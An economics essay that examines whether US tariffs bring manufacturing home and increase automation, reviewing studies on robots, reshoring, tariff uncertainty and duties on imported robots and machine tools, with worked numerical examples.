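According to the LSE post, reshoring added about 535,000 professional jobs across the sample and had no effect on employment in elementary occupations. The theory in the published version, *Robots, reshoring, and the lot of low-skilled workers*, also predicts higher pay for skilled workers and no gain for the unskilled.

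Tariffs also increase reshoring in this model, and Krenz and colleagues report the same relationship in their data. That supports premise 4. But a firm in the model can only use workers at home, use workers abroad, or bring production back and use robots. Reshored production is therefore automated by assumption, so the model can't show that it would be automated in practice.

Dijkstra and Wacker reach a different conclusion using data on 15 manufacturing industries in 35 countries in the decade before 2018. In industries that added robots, value added, employment, domestic inputs and foreign inputs all rose by about the same proportion, so the domestic input ratio did not change.

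Much of the disagreement comes from which industries each study compares. Krenz and her co-authors used only industries that were reshoring by their definition, which left out any that bought robots while moving further abroad. Among the industries they used, more robots went with more reshoring. Dijkstra and Wacker also find this link among the quarter or so of industries that may have reshored, but not across all industries. They call an industrial policy built around the industries that may have reshored "a strategy that bets on losers". Those industries had mediocre growth, and some may have replaced foreign parts because supplies had become uncertain.

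Their sample is better for judging whether robots bring production home in general. But the results are only correlations, and they come from years when most tariffs were low, so they provide little evidence of what firms would do at a tariff of 50%.

The reasons firms give for reshoring fit both claims about robots. Faber cites a 2019 report by Eurofound, an EU research agency, in which automation of production was among the top three reasons European firms brought work back. Some of these firms may have done so because machines had made production at home affordable, which would support the first claim. Others may have already decided to bring a production line home, bought machines for it, and then named automation as a reason.

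### Why robots can increase imports

A robot affects a firm's imports in two opposite ways. The displacement effect reduces them, because the robot does at home what foreign workers used to do. The productivity effect increases them, because lower costs let the firm sell more, and every extra unit needs parts. Together,

growth in imports = (1 − share of imported parts displaced) × (1 + growth in sales) − 1.

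Suppose a product contains $10 of imported parts, and robots take over $1 of that work and let the firm cut its price by 5%. Imports rise only if unit sales grow by more than 11%. If each 1% off the price brings about 3% more sales, sales grow by 17% and imports by 5%. If it brings only 1% more, sales grow by 5% and imports fall by 5%. A robot that takes over welding the firm already did itself displaces no imports, so any growth in sales raises imports.

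In Spain the productivity effect seems to have been stronger. *The Impact of Robot Adoption on Global Sourcing* (Cilekoglu, Moreno and Ramos, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 2006 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots bought more inputs from both foreign and domestic suppliers and used more suppliers. The increase was largest for purchases from independent suppliers abroad. An earlier study by Stapleton and Webb, summarised by Cilekoglu and colleagues, used data on Spanish firms from 1990 to 2016 and found that robots increased imports and made firms more likely to buy from low-wage countries.

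In Cilekoglu and colleagues' model, a robot alone may not bring work home, because a firm that starts making a part it used to buy also needs a building, an inventory and other equipment, all of which must grow with its sales. The firm saves on shipping and on supervising a distant supplier, but if the new plant costs enough, it will keep buying the part from abroad even when a robot could make it more cheaply.

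Firm-level results like these can exaggerate the effect on a whole country. Cilekoglu and colleagues cite research finding that Spanish firms that adopted robots grew while firms that never did shrank. Some of the adopters' extra imports may therefore have replaced imports by their rivals.

A broader study by Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers does not have that problem, because it compares countries and industries. Faber reports its main finding, that robots in rich countries increased imports from developing countries and increased exports to them even more. He adds that the rise in imports disappears when the analysis is limited to the United States. American firms had sent a lot of routine assembly to Mexico, and robots can take over that kind of work, so displacement may have mattered more in the United States.

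Tariffs have no productivity effect of this kind. A duty on foreign parts gives a firm a reason to replace them, but it also raises the firm's costs, so its sales will probably fall. Evidence that robots increase imports therefore counts against the idea that robots alone bring work home, but it doesn't show whether a high enough tariff would.

### Moving out of an automated country

Many of the factories that American tariffs target use robots, unlike the manual factories discussed so far. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and the United States almost 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

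China also has far more factory workers, so robot density is a fairer comparison. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the federation's 2025 figures of 32.3 robots per thousand manufacturing workers in the United States, 19.3 in China and 6.4 in Mexico.

Older reports often put China ahead of the United States because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) used to give China a density of 47 robots per 1,000 factory workers. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael calculated that this figure implied only 37 million Chinese factory workers, apparently because it left out private and rural companies. A census had counted 105 million, plus 18 million self-employed. IFR has since revised China's density for 2024 to 16.6. That may be slightly too low, since with about 2 million robots it implies 120 million workers, close to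 the census total including the self-employed. Without them, China's density in 2025 would be nearer 23, still well below the American figure.

On these averages, a job that moves from China to the United States goes to a place with more robots. But tariffs shift the production of particular products, and robot use varies widely between industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) breaks down China's 2025 robot installations, and IFR gives preliminary American figures for the same year.

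| Industry | Robots installed in China | In the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 96,400 | about 3,000 | 32 |
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | about 3,000 | 26 |
| Automotive | 78,900 | 13,500 | 6 |
| All industries | 354,000 | almost 38,500 | 9 |

China has eight to ten times as many factory workers as the United States, so across all industries the two countries are adding robots at about the same rate per worker. American carmakers are probably adding them faster than Chinese carmakers, while Chinese electronics makers are almost certainly adding them faster than American ones. The rates in electronics would be equal only if the industry's share of factory workers were three or four times as large in China as in the United States. These rates count new installations rather than all robots in use, but new installations are a good guide to how a recently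 built factory works.

Robot density also depends on how much each worker produces. China has roughly five times as many robots as the United States, but its manufacturing output is worth less than twice as much, according to World Bank figures. Chinese factories use more than twice as many robots per dollar of output. Chinese goods are cheaper, so the gap per kettle or phone is smaller.

Moving production from China to the United States can therefore make it less automated while raising American robot density. Suppose a Chinese phone factory has 60 robots per thousand workers and its American replacement has 40. The new plant raises the American average because that average is only 32.3.

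The most likely reason a plant with higher wages would use fewer machines is that it makes fewer units. Suppose a Chinese factory makes 25,000 units a year, of which Americans buy 3,000, and each unit contains $60 of materials. With the machine from the worked example, a unit costs $67.60. An American plant that makes only 3,000 units would spend $118 on each by machine and $100 by hand. A tariff above 48% would bring production of those 3,000 units to the United States, where workers would make them by hand. The share of the world's supply made by machine would then fall from 100% to 88%.

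If Americans bought 6,000 units, the new plant would use a machine too, and a tariff of 38% would be enough. The world would have two machines instead of one, making the same number of units with the same amount of human labour. Robot makers would report a sale, and American robot density would probably rise, but no work would have shifted from people to machines.

Products like this are also the easiest to bring home. Dijkstra and Wacker quote Gunter Erfurt of the solar-panel maker Meyer Burger, who said of his industry that "you can produce everywhere you want, due to automation". In the original example, with $20 of materials, it took a 54% tariff to bring home work that people did by hand abroad. If both factories ran the machine at 25,000 units a year, a 23% tariff would be enough. A moderate tariff is therefore most likely to bring back production that has little left to automate.

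The gap in average density may not last either. China's density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, or about 20% a year, while the American figure rose by 5% in the latest year. At those rates China would overtake the United States in about four years, not much longer than a company needs to plan, build and start up a large factory.

Companies that relocate production can still bring automation with them. Brazilian carmakers installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and IFR thinks investment by Chinese car companies was the most likely reason. A Chinese manufacturer that built a factory in Ohio would probably bring its production methods. An American company bringing work back from a Chinese contractor may never have owned those methods, in which case it would have to develop or buy them.

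Production that leaves China because of tariffs may move to Mexico instead of the United States. Mexico has a third as many robots per worker as China, so an order that moves there to avoid a tariff will, on average, go to a less automated factory. Factories in Mexico installed fewer than 5,200 robots in 2025, down 7% from the year before, in the third straight year of decline.

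## How tariffs and tariff uncertainty affect automation across the economy

When a tariff moves production, firms must decide whether to buy machines without knowing how long the tariff will last. Under Premise 5, neither this uncertainty nor higher machine prices cancel the gain from producing domestically. Uncertainty could discourage or encourage the purchase. A firm may delay buying a machine, but its customers may also look for a domestic supplier because they can't predict next year's import duty.

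### What a firm gains by waiting

Suppose a machine costs $100 and a firm that buys it can't get the money back. The machine's future earnings are worth $150 if a tariff stays and $70 if the government removes it. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the firm will know which one occurred in a year.

If the firm buys today, it gains 0.5 × $150 + 0.5 × $70 − $100, or $10 on average. If it waits, it buys only if the tariff has stayed, so it gains $50 or nothing. At 10% interest, waiting is worth 0.5 × $50 ÷ 1.1, or about $22.70 today. Buying now is profitable, but the firm does about $12.70 better by waiting.

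It would buy at once if it were confident enough about the tariff. If the probability that the tariff stays is *p*,

gain from buying now = 80*p* − 30, and gain from waiting = 50*p* ÷ 1.1.

Buying now is better than waiting only when *p* is above 87%. A firm that had to buy now or never would buy whenever *p* was above 37.5%. Between those two figures, a firm that can wait does so, even though buying now would be profitable on average.

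A higher tariff does little to make the firm buy sooner, because a firm that waits can buy the machine a year later if the tariff stays and still get most of the benefit. If the tariff is equally likely to stay or go, the machine would have to be worth $430 with the tariff, instead of $150, for the firm to buy it today. Reducing the possible loss is much more effective. If a customer promised enough orders to make the machine worth $96 even without the tariff, the firm would buy at once. Resale would protect the firm less, because the next owner would have little use for the tooling and programming.

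Waiting is also worthwhile only if the firm learns something. In the example, it would wait up to nine years for a definite answer. But firms have not had definite answers about American tariffs. When the Section 122 tariff expired in July 2026, new duties took effect the same day. A firm that expects tariffs to be just as unpredictable in 2030 has less reason to wait than one that expects them to be settled next year.

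In the meantime, the firm may be able to fill orders with overtime or agency workers, which further lowers the cost of waiting. In that case, uncertainty favours workers over machines. But it can also discourage permanent hiring, since a firm can't recover what it spends on recruitment and training. In *Does Trade Policy Uncertainty Affect Global Economic Activity?* (2019), Federal Reserve Board economists Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues expected higher uncertainty to make firms delay investment and hire fewer people.

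### How uncertainty could increase automation

The model by Firooz and colleagues includes this reason to wait and still predicts more automation. Manufacturers in the model combine domestic parts with imported parts, which they must order a quarter in advance. The cost of importing fluctuates, and a rise in uncertainty means larger fluctuations around the same average cost.

Home producers can make parts with unskilled workers alone or with robots and skilled workers. When a producer has an unfilled job, it draws a random one-off cost of giving the work to a robot. It automates the job if

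cost of the robot < value of the automated job − value of keeping the job open.

If the robot costs too much, the producer tries to hire someone, and if nobody takes the job, the producer can consider a robot again next quarter. An open job is therefore valuable partly because the producer can still automate it later. In normal times, producers in the model automate 9.6% of their unfilled jobs each quarter.

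More uncertainty changes this decision in three ways. Manufacturers order fewer imports and more domestic parts, which makes an automated job more valuable. Households save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates and raises the present value of a robot's future earnings. Uncertainty also makes waiting more valuable, which discourages automation. With the parameter values Firooz and colleagues chose, the first two effects outweigh the third, so robot density rises, more unskilled workers lose their jobs, and the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers widens.

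The interest rate matters little. For the $600,000 machine in the earlier example, a fall of one percentage point saves $6,000 a year and lowers the break-even wage from $18.75 to $18. Firooz and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which the country can borrow and lend abroad at a fixed world interest rate. That removes the savings effect, but automation still rises by about as much. The predicted rise in automation therefore depends mainly on manufacturers switching to domestic parts.

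The model leaves out one of the easiest ways to avoid that switch, which is buying from a different foreign country. It treats the rest of the world as a single place with a single trade cost, so a manufacturer worried about tariffs on China can't turn to Vietnam, a limitation Firooz and colleagues acknowledge. Firms in the model also don't choose where to build factories. If imports arrive without a delay, manufacturers in the model switch less and robot density rises less.

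The other important assumption is that unskilled workers take time and money to find and stay in a job for two and a half years on average. Uncertainty therefore makes producers cautious about hiring. But manufacturers still want more domestically made parts, so producers use robots to make them. When Firooz and colleagues held the rate of automation constant, producers hired more people and unemployment fell. A plant that can easily bring in agency workers for a year needs robots less than the model's producers do.

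In the model, producers automate more if uncertainty lasts longer. In the main version, half of any increase in uncertainty disappears in about four years. When Firooz and colleagues extended this to about 17 years, they found more reshoring and more automation, which they attribute to a stronger switch away from imports. The result also makes sense because firms have little reason to wait for uncertainty to end if it is likely to last for decades.

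It is harder to say how well the model applies to the tariffs of 2025 and 2026. A typical surprise in the model changes trade costs by about 0.2% in a quarter, but the American duty on the kettle maker's goods rose by ten percentage points in August 2025 and fell by ten the following February. Surprises that large would strengthen both the reason to buy at home and the reason to wait, but it is unclear which would grow faster.

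### Evidence from American industries

Firooz and colleagues compared the model with data on 12 American manufacturing industries from 2004 to 2018. They tested whether industries that had relied more on imported parts in 2004 gained more robots when trade policy became more uncertain. In the May 2024 working paper, the estimated relationship is

log of robot density = 5.298 × initial import share × log of uncertainty + industry effect + year effect.

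The industry effect controls for permanent differences between industries, and the year effect controls for anything that affects all industries equally in a given year. If imported parts are worth 10% of output in one industry and 20% in another, the estimate implies that robot density rises by about 44% more in the second industry when the uncertainty index doubles. Imports of parts also fell more in the exposed industries, and the decline was clearest for imports from China.

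The estimate is statistically significant, but Firooz and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and do not claim to have shown a causal effect. They had only 161 observations, and the uncertainty index has the same value for every industry in a given year. Uncertainty rose towards the end of the period, and the regression does not include a separate trend for each industry. If import-heavy industries such as electronics were already buying more robots each year for other reasons, the estimated effect of uncertainty would include some of that growth.

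Some of the effect may also come from industries with hardly any robots. The lowest density in the data is equivalent to one robot for about 700,000 workers. Buying a second robot there would double the density, which counts as much in this regression as a doubling in a highly automated industry. This may help explain why the implied effects are so large. An increase of one standard deviation in an industry's exposure to uncertainty goes with 3.7 times as many robots per worker, which is hard to believe as a response to uncertainty alone.

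In an October 2024 revision, Firooz and colleagues controlled for each industry's average tariff, and the coefficient fell only slightly, to 5.251. The estimated effect of tariffs themselves was 18.21, with a standard error of 85.48, which is too imprecise to show whether higher tariffs go with more robots or fewer. Tariffs had varied little within each industry because most of the study period came before the increases that began in 2018.

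The study appeared in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025. In a September 2025 article for the San Francisco Fed, Firooz and colleagues extended the data to 2022 and again found that exposed industries cut imports and added robots relative to others. They found almost no difference in employment, and noted that some estimates were imprecise. The added years include the pandemic, when shipping delays gave firms another reason to bring supplies closer to home. The data end before April 2025, when the uncertainty index reached a record high.

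### Why these comparisons can't give a national total

Even if uncertainty caused the entire difference between industries, total automation could still have fallen. Suppose an import-heavy industry and another industry would each buy 100 robots in a normal year. The table shows two ways they might respond to more uncertainty.

| | Import-heavy industry | Other industry | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
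| Normal year | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Uncertainty encourages both | 130 | 110 | 20 | 240 |
| Uncertainty discourages the other industry | 100 | 80 | 20 | 180 |

The two industries differ by 20 robots in both uncertain years, although their combined total rises in one year and falls in the other. The year effect absorbs any change the industries share, so the regression can't distinguish these cases. If uncertainty made every firm in the country postpone a tenth of its robot orders, the estimate of 5.298 would barely change.

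Studies of total investment suggest that firms postpone investing when trade policy is uncertain. In *The Economic Effects of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019) measured uncertainty from newspaper articles, companies' earnings calls and tariff rates. Firooz and colleagues used the newspaper index from this study. Caldara et al. found that greater uncertainty reduced investment, in data on both individual firms and the whole economy, and estimated that it reduced American investment by about 1.5% in 2018.

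Robot purchases could still have risen that year, because even a boom in them would barely change total investment. American businesses invest trillions of dollars a year, so 1.5% is tens of billions, while all the robots that North American companies ordered in 2025 cost $2.25 billion before integration. Firooz and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation, in which uncertainty leads firms to buy robots that replace both workers and the ordinary equipment those workers would have used. This is a conjecture, because their model contains no ordinary equipment. In the model, total output rises when trade becomes more uncertain, whereas Caldara and colleagues find that economic activity falls.

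Buying a robot cell is as hard to reverse as most other investments, so the simplest expectation is that uncertainty delays these purchases too. The industry comparison is a reason to expect a smaller delay, or even an increase in purchases, in industries that depend on imported parts, but it is not good evidence that tariff uncertainty has increased automation nationwide.

### Why a permanent tariff could slow automation

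A government could remove the uncertainty by making a tariff permanent. In the model by Auray and colleagues, a permanent tariff slows automation. Firms in the model differ in productivity, decide whether to enter the market and whether to export, and can use either workers or robots for routine tasks. The government returns the tariff revenue to households.

The tariff leads customers to buy more domestic goods. This attracts new firms for a while, giving customers more domestic products to choose from, but each firm produces less on average. Trade shrinks. Production of intermediate goods (those used to make other products) also falls, measured at prices that exclude taxes such as the tariff.

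A tariff can discourage automation if it attracts new firms and leaves each one producing less. In the worked example, a machine must make about 4,700 units a year to pay for itself at home. Suppose two firms each make 5,000 units by machine, and a tariff raises total home sales to 12,000 and attracts a third firm. Each firm now makes 4,000 units, too few to justify buying a new machine, even though the industry produces 20% more. The two older firms would keep using their machines until they wore out, so the move away from automation would take years.

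But having more firms is probably not the whole explanation. In an earlier model of the American economy, from Auray and Eyquem's *On automation, labor reallocation and welfare*, rising entry costs slowed the adoption of robots. If firms automated less only because there were more of them, higher entry costs, which reduce the number of firms, should have sped up adoption.

The 2026 paper emphasises costs instead. The tariff lowers the cost of making one more unit relative to consumer prices, which makes automation less attractive. A tariff raises consumer prices because they include the prices of imports. If wages do not keep up, labour becomes cheaper relative to the things people buy. Suppose machine prices rise by 3% along with other prices, while wages stay the same. The break-even wage in the worked example rises from $18.75 to about $19.30, so a firm that pays $19 an hour no longer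 has a reason to automate.

This directly challenges the first half of the popular argument. Labour becomes more expensive for a kettle maker that moves to Ohio, but a tariff can make labour cheaper relative to machines for firms already there. In the model, workers in routine jobs gain from this and from the tariff revenue they receive. Fewer of them train for other work, which probably also helps keep routine labour plentiful.

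The March 2026 abstract by Auray and colleagues describes a temporary slowdown in automation, while the current abstract describes a persistent shift towards routine labour. The result may have changed, since the newer model puts more emphasis on which firms export, but both descriptions can also be true at once. Suppose the number of robots normally grows by 4% a year and a tariff permanently lowers the number firms want by 5%. Firms buy fewer robots until the stock is 5% below its old path, and then growth returns to 4%. The slowdown is temporary, but the country remains about 16 months behind.

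The current version also draws on the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Auray and colleagues report that this episode supports two parts of the model, the shift of tasks towards routine workers and the timing of firms' entry. The evidence is useful because it concerns an actual rise in tariffs, but it can't show whether the effect persists because the pandemic disrupted factories, wages and trade within two years of the first duties. Uncertainty about tariffs also rose at the same time as the tariffs themselves, so it is difficult to separate their effects on firms.

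### Where the two models agree

In Firooz and colleagues' model, automation rises when trade policy becomes more uncertain but falls when trade costs rise and uncertainty stays the same. The second result is consistent with the other model, which links trade policy to less automation.

| Model | What changes | Effect on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Firooz and colleagues | Trade costs become less predictable, with the same average | Rises |
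| Firooz and colleagues | Trade costs rise | Falls |
| Auray and colleagues | A permanent tariff, with revenue returned to households | Falls |
| Auray and Eyquem | Trade costs fall | Rises slightly |

All three models therefore predict effects in the same direction when trade becomes more expensive, even though they treat the money differently. In the model by Firooz and colleagues, a trade cost is a pure loss that nobody receives, whereas a tariff raises revenue that the government can return to households.

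In Firooz and colleagues' model, more expensive imports reduce automation by raising the cost of making final goods. Producers pay for robots in final goods, so when those goods become more expensive relative to domestically made parts, robots cost more relative to the income they generate. Greater uncertainty does not raise the average cost of imports in the same way, but manufacturers still move their orders to domestic producers, who have to choose between robots and workers they are reluctant to hire.

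The result for higher trade costs may not hold in the long run. Firooz and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 between domestic and imported parts. If imports become 10% more expensive, manufacturers buy about 7% fewer of them but spend 2% more on them, which leaves less to spend at home. The assumption suits the short run, but they cite research by Boehm and co-authors in which the response of trade to tariffs rises from about 0.76 at first to about 2 later. With a response of 2, manufacturers would spend about 9% less on imports, and domestic producers could gain enough business to justify more machines.

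None of the three models includes a factory like the kettle maker's, which moves from a low-wage country to a high-wage one. In Auray and colleagues' model, home firms enter and grow, and in Firooz and colleagues' model, manufacturers can buy parts in either country. A tariff high enough to move whole factories could add robots at those factories while slowing automation at firms already in the country. Which effect is larger would depend mostly on how much production moves.

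### Uncertainty abroad and uncertainty at home

Evidence from other countries supports part of the link between uncertainty and reshoring. *Global value chains in a world of uncertainty and automation* (Faber, Kilic and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 industries in 18 developed countries between 2000 and 2014, excluding the years around the financial crisis. It measures uncertainty in 17 developing countries by how often the word "uncertain" and its variants appeared in Economist Intelligence Unit reports. An industry counted as more exposed if it bought more of its inputs from those countries in 2000.

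On average, exposed industries did not reshore significantly more than others, but those where robots can do a large share of the work clearly did. In these industries, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the use of domestic inputs relative to inputs from developing countries by about 7%. Industries where robots could do less of the work turned to suppliers in other developed countries instead.

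Reshoring by a large country could itself create uncertainty in the countries that lose the orders. Faber and his co-authors therefore repeated the analysis without the five largest buyers, which include the United States and Germany and account for almost 70% of the imports. The effect became smaller but remained significant. It also held when they used only events that reshoring was unlikely to have caused, such as the corruption scandal at the Brazilian oil company Petrobras.

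The study by Faber and colleagues supports the idea that firms reshore work more readily when a machine can do it, but it provides less evidence that they then buy the machines. The researchers classified industries by the kinds of jobs they had in the United States in 1980 rather than by their robot purchases, which might have had other causes. They did not test whether uncertainty increased those purchases.

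It is also unclear how much production returned from abroad. The ratio rose because industries bought fewer inputs from developing countries, while their use of domestic inputs did not increase. Faber and colleagues suggest that firms began making the parts themselves, which would not be recorded as purchases from a domestic supplier. But imports could also fall if an industry produced less or used fewer foreign parts in each product.

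The source of the uncertainty also matters. If a political crisis makes supplies from Brazil unreliable, a factory in Ohio is a safer alternative, and its owner can expect it to stay useful after the crisis. But the Ohio factory is itself a risky investment if the uncertainty is about US trade policy. For example, a carmaker worried about tariffs on its wiring from Mexico may ask a supplier in Texas to make it instead. The supplier then has to decide whether to buy a machine that will pay for itself only if the tariff lasts or the carmaker promises to keep buying after it ends.

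## Tariffs on robots, machine tools and chips

The Texas supplier may also have to pay more for the machine, since it probably comes from abroad. The second half of premise 5 is that more expensive machines do not cancel the gain from producing at home. American factories buy mostly foreign robots, so a duty on those robots is close to a tax on automation.

### Who makes the machines

The United States relies on imports for most types of robots and industrial machinery, according to a White House fact sheet quoted by Stan (2026) in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*. The quoted claim gives no percentage, but it is supported by the dominance of Japanese and European companies in the industrial robot market (Le Fil Robotique, *La Maison-Blanche rend sa décision au titre de la Section 232*, 2026). The best known are FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, ABB of Switzerland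 and KUKA of Germany, which has a Chinese owner. Few companies make industrial robots in the United States, though FANUC, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced investments there, according to SunMedia (2026).

The figures are better for machine tools, which cut, grind and press metal. Americans bought $11.4 billion of them in 2025, of which $5.8 billion, or 51%, were imported, according to survey data in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026). American plants build simple and mid-range mills and lathes in large numbers, while the more precise machines tend to come from Japan, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The average imported machining centre cost about $196,000 in 2024, roughly twice Sun's estimate for a machine from Haas, the largest North American builder.

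A workshop that needs an ordinary mill can therefore avoid the duty by buying an American one. This is much harder for a company that needs a precision grinder or a gear grinder. Sun could not confirm that anyone builds these in volume in the United States. Robot makers need such machines to produce gears and bearings.

### Duties already in force

The United States already taxes imported robots through its duties on steel. Since 6 April 2026, it has charged the Section 232 metal duties on the full value of many machines that contain steel or aluminium, instead of only the value of the metal inside. The White House's *Annex III* (2026) lists industrial robots, machining centres, belt conveyors and injection-moulding machines among the goods that temporarily face a reduced rate.

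According to the trade group AEC's *New Section 232 Proclamation Reshapes Tariff Treatment for Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026), the ordinary duty and the metal duty together total at most 15% for most countries until the end of 2027. The metal duty then rises to 25%. It applies only if the metal makes up at least 15% of the machine's weight, and the rate is 10% if the metal qualifies as American. Robots are on the steel list only, so a robot arm made mostly of aluminium might avoid the metal duty.

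Most other machine tools are not on the list. Machining centres are the only type in the machine-tool customs categories subject to the metal duty, according to MTA (2026), a British trade association. Machining centres account for about a quarter of American machine-tool imports by value. Lathes, grinders and presses normally face the general duties that began in July 2026, which exempt goods under Section 232 duties, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

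| Imported machine | Duty until the end of 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot or machining centre with enough steel | 15% of full value | 25% |
| The same machine from China | 15%, plus up to 25% under the 2018 tariffs | 25%, plus up to 25% |
| Lathe, grinder or press | Usually 10% or 12.5% | No change scheduled |

In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots to a list of products barred on national security grounds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*. The ban is stricter than a tariff because companies can't import the robots by paying a duty and are limited to what American manufacturers can supply. Few factories use these robots yet, so the ban matters mainly for future automation.

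### Machines built at home

Buying an American machine doesn't avoid these duties entirely, because its builder pays them on steel and parts. Suppose an American machining centre would cost $200,000 without duties, including $30,000 of steel and $50,000 of imported parts. If the 50% duty on steel raises the American steel price by the full 50%, the steel costs $15,000 more. A 15% duty on the parts adds $7,500. The builder's costs rise by $22,500, while a foreign rival selling a similar machine for $200,000 pays a duty of $30,000. The American builder's advantage is only $7,500, and the customer pays more for either machine.

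Tariffs on materials and parts could cancel the advantage that a tariff on foreign lathes gives American builders. The duty on a $200,000 foreign lathe might be 10%, or $20,000. If the American builder used the same materials and paid 10% on its imported parts, its costs would also rise by $20,000. Steel prices may rise by less than the full duty, which would leave the American builder better off, but a tariff on machines can't protect their builders much if the tariff on steel is higher.

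Robot parts are also on the reduced-rate list, so a company that assembles robots in Ohio from Japanese gears may pay the same 15% tariff on the gears as a rival pays on imported finished robots. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that officials are to discuss price floors for critical minerals with trading partners. A floor on rare earth prices would make the magnets in robot motors more expensive.

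### Who bears the duty

Whether buyers or foreign manufacturers bear a duty on robots depends partly on how much competition the manufacturers face. When many of them compete and profits are thin, they can't absorb the duty for long, so buyers pay nearly all of it. If the market has only a few large manufacturers with comfortable margins, they have more room to cut their prices, though they may not.

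Suppose only one company sells a robot, at a price of $50,000, and each robot costs it $30,000 to make and deliver. The government then charges a duty of $10,000 per robot. If each $1,000 increase in price loses the same number of customers, the company's most profitable price rises to $55,000, and the company bears half of the duty. But if each 1% increase in price always reduces sales by 2.5%, the company keeps the same percentage markup and charges about $66,700, so buyers pay more than the entire duty. Both kinds of demand are consistent with the original price of $50,000, so knowing that supply is concentrated isn't enough to tell who pays the duty.

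Buyers probably bear more of the tariff because of switching costs. A factory whose technicians know FANUC's software, and whose spare parts fit FANUC's arms, will not change brands over a few thousand dollars. A workshop buying its first robot also can't bargain for a discount the way a large carmaker ordering hundreds can.

Recent prices are also inconclusive. The average North American robot price rose 16%, about what a 15% duty would add if passed on in full, but the average value of Japanese shipments, which excludes American duties, rose by just as much.

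### The Section 232 inquiry

The government may add a separate duty on robots and machinery. The Secretary of Commerce opened an inquiry into these imports on 2 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Besides robots, it covered machinery such as machining centres, lathes, grinders, presses, industrial furnaces and laser cutters (ifeng, 2026). An inquiry can take up to 270 days, which put the deadline in May 2026, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery* (2025). But the Secretary reported to the president within the 90 days before 28 October, according to that day's proclamation (White House, 2026), so the report came no earlier than the end of July.

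The Secretary found that the country imports these products in quantities and circumstances that "threaten to impair the national security". The proclamation accepts this finding and describes American production as too small to meet national security needs, Stan reports. It also warns of cybersecurity weaknesses in parts from unnamed foreign entities. It sets no duty but requires the Secretary and the US Trade Representative to negotiate with trading partners of their choice and report to the president within 180 days, which Sun calculates as 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, the options include tariffs, quotas, fees and a programme to encourage investment in American production.

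The 180-day deadline is for a progress report, not an agreement. This was the third time in three months that Trump had chosen talks after a Section 232 inquiry, having done the same for aircraft in July and wind turbines earlier in October, according to AiSeek's *Trump opts for trade talks, not immediate tariffs* (2026). A new duty in spring 2027 is possible but far from certain.

Manufacturers that buy machines had argued against a tariff on them. PaperAge's *Forest Industry Urges Exemption on Industrial Machinery Tariffs* (2026) describes a letter in which 24 forestry and paper organisations argued that duties would raise costs for mills that have few or no American machines to choose from. These organisations would benefit from cheaper equipment, but their argument is sound. Where no American company makes the machine, a duty can't move the order to a domestic supplier in the near term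 and can only make the investment more expensive.

A duty would also raise larger stakes for the manufacturers that use these machines than for the companies that make them. The proclamation puts American production of this equipment at about $86 billion in 2024 and shipments of manufactured goods at about $7.1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026). By those figures, manufacturing is more than eighty times as large as the industry a duty would protect.

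### Chips

Automation depends on chips, both in robots and in the data centres that run AI software. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow range of chips and began talks about the rest, AiSeek reports. The proclamation, published on govinfo, followed a finding that imports of AI chips threaten national security when they do not help build the American technology supply chain.

As signed in January, the chip tariff order exempted chips for use in American data centres, as well as chips for research, repairs, start-ups and civilian industrial use. Most of the chips still subject to the duty pass through the United States on their way to buyers abroad. In *Trump Signs Proclamations on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals*, the National Association of Manufacturers welcomed the decision to secure access to chips for uses such as factory robots and industrial machinery. The duty should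 therefore have little effect on American companies that buy robots or rent computing power.

Other data-centre equipment gets less favourable treatment. The White House's list of machines subject to duties of up to 15% includes large transformers and circuit boards for computer power supplies. If such equipment made up 5% of the cost of a data centre, the duty would add less than 1% to the total. A 15% duty would raise costs much more for a factory that buys little besides machines. If the government withdrew the exemption for AI chips, a duty on them would add far more to the cost of a data centre than the duty on other equipment does.

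### The worked example with a dearer machine

In the worked example, the machine costs $600,000 installed. Suppose a third of that, $200,000, is imported hardware, and the rest is engineering, programming and other local work. A 25% duty adds $50,000 if the buyer bears all of it. With interest and depreciation at 20%, the yearly cost of the machine rises by $10,000, from $150,000 to $160,000. At 10,000 units a year, the cost of producing at home rises from $43 to $44 a unit, so the tariff needed to bring the work home rises from 54% to 57%.

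| | No duty | 15% duty | 25% duty | 25% duty, hardware two-thirds of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine cost in a year | $150,000 | $156,000 | $160,000 | $170,000 |
| Break-even wage | $18.75 | $19.50 | $20.00 | $21.25 |
| Units a year needed at a wage of $40 | 4,688 | 4,875 | 5,000 | 5,313 |
| Tariff that brings the work home | 54% | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| Delay for a firm still waiting to automate | – | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |

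The duty on the machine is a minor cost for a firm deciding whether to reshore. Even with the duty, making 10,000 units a year by machine costs $16 less per unit than making them by hand. The government could offset the duty by raising the tariff on the product by three or four percentage points.

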